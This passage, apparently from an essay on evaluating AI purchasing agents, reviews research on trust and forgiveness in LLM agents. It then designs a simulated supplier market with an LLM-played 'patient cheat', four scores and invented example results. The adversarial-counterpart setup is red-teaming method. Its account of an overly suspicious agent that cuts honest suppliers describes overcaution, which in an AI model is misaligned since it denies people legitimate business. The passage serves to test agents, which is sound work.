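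The larger models played each condition only once, so their figures are imprecise. The rates after a defection also combine all opponents, including programs that always defect, so they probably understate how readily a model would forgive a partner that defects once.

Remembering more past dealings does not necessarily help agents cooperate. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven open models play copies of themselves for up to 500 rounds and varied how many past rounds they could see. In 18 of 28 combinations of model and game, the models cooperated less when they saw a longer history, though some of the drops were small. In the trust game, Gemma 3 12B cooperated 51% of the time when it saw two past rounds and 10% when it saw 80. When the researchers replaced 78 of the 80 rounds with invented rounds of cooperation, most of the lost cooperation came back, so the content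 of the history mattered more than its length.

In three-player games, adding even one agent with a long memory could spread the distrust to the whole group. Removing the step-by-step reasoning generally made the models less sensitive to a long history, perhaps because they no longer listed every past defection before deciding.

Chen's agents learned to trust from experience, while many of these agents learned to distrust. The likely reason for the difference is that D behaved the same way however the others treated it. When both players respond to each other, the record also includes their retaliation, which gives them more reason for distrust. A firm shouldn't address this by showing its agent a made-up history of cooperation, because that would also hide the record of a counterpart that cheats. But it can test whether the agent does better with a short table of counts than with a full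 transcript.

### A test for a purchasing agent

The pump manufacturer could build a simulated market in which its agent orders seals every week for a year, choosing how much to pay each supplier in advance. The firm controls the suppliers and includes at least four kinds:

| Supplier | Conduct | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | Delivers 95% of orders in full and misses the rest at random | Keep ordering after a single failure |
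| Honest but in difficulty | Misses four orders during a rubber shortage, then delivers as before | Cut the stakes during the shortage and restore them afterwards |
| Patient cheat | Fills every order until an advance payment is large enough to be worth stealing | Never pay more in advance than the limit allows |
| Bystander | Delivers reliably and has no link to any supplier that fails | Carry on as usual |

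The firm then changes one feature of the failures at a time. It can compare one, two and four missed orders, or put two missed orders at the start, together in the middle, or ten weeks apart. It can also keep the missed orders the same and change their cause, so that the agent faces a miscount, a shortage it can confirm from rubber prices, or an excuse it cannot check. To compare schedules fairly, the firm should measure trust after the same number of orders since the last failure, unlike in Chen's averages. Each run also needs a matching run in which nobody fails, and a copy of the agent without memory to show how it behaves by default.

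A real patient cheat would study the agent, so a fixed script is not enough to play one. The firm can instead give the role to another language model, show it the purchasing agent's instructions, and tell it to steal as much as it can. Some honest suppliers should also react, such as by raising their prices or leaving when the agent keeps demanding inspections, so that the test captures the harm that suspicion causes. In *CoopEval*, contracts increased cooperation more than records did, so the firm should also run the test with the refund and escrow terms it really uses.

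Some of the scenarios can come from existing research. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) tests forgiveness with eight short scenarios, including a trust game after an earlier betrayal. It also makes a model more forgiving by adjusting its internal activations, but the opposite adjustment sometimes makes the model seem more forgiving too. A designer who adjusts an agent this way would have to repeat the whole test.

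The results may depend on details that should not matter. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested 12 open models in classic experiments and found that listing two actions in the opposite order cut one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points. Such changes in presentation had no clear effect in 63 of 71 comparisons, but a firm cannot know in advance which changes will affect its results. It should therefore shuffle the order of the options and use several wordings.

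How the counterpart is described can also affect an agent's behavior. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) told models either that they were playing another AI agent or that they were playing themselves. This changed GPT-4o's average contribution to a shared pool by as much as 3 points out of 10, but by less than 1 point when the researchers reworded the prompts and stopped repeating the rules. The firm should describe every supplier in the same way unless it wants to test the effect of a label.

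Ten runs per condition are too few to detect moderate differences. If an agent drops a supplier in about half of all runs, the difference between two conditions has a standard error of 22 percentage points with ten runs each, and 7 points with a hundred.

### Four scores

Profit alone is a poor score because, like a score in Axelrod's tournaments, it depends on the opponents. *Interactive Benchmarks* (2026) therefore also reports how often a model cooperates in a repeated trust game and how often it defects after its opponent has cooperated. A purchasing agent needs scores for mistakes in both directions:

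- **Losses to cheats:** the money that cheats take, minus any profit the agent made with them beforehand.
- **Cooperation lost with honest partners:** the profit from worthwhile orders that the agent did not place with honest suppliers, including the one in difficulty.
- **Spread to bystanders:** the drop in what the agent risks on uninvolved suppliers after another supplier fails, compared with the twin run.
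- **Time to recover:** the number of weeks after a supplier's last failure until the agent again risks at least 90% of what it risks in the twin run.

The firm should measure recovery in weeks, not deliveries, because the agent may have stopped ordering. It should also report how many runs end without a recovery, since leaving those runs out of the average would make the most suspicious agents seem to regain trust quickly.

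The results below are invented. They show two agents that fail in opposite ways in the same market. Each run includes one patient cheat, and an agent can earn up to $10,000 in profit from the honest suppliers.

| Invented results, average per run | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Losses to the cheat | $4,600 | $50 |
| Profit missed with honest suppliers | $400 | $4,950 |
| Cut in orders from bystanders after another's failure | 0% | 35% |
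| Time to recover after the shortage | 2 weeks | No recovery in 8 runs out of 10 |
| Overall profit | $5,000 | $5,000 |

Agent A needs a lower cap on advance payments, while Agent B needs probes and a separate record for each supplier. The firm couldn't see either problem from overall profit. If runs averaged *c* cheats instead of one, Agent A would earn an average of 9,600 − 4,600*c* dollars per run and Agent B 5,050 − 50*c*. With one cheat in every five runs, A would average $8,680 and B $5,040. With two cheats in every run, A would average $400 and B $4,950. The firm should weight the scores by how often it expects to meet each kind of supplier, and check whether its choice of agent would change if that guess were wrong.
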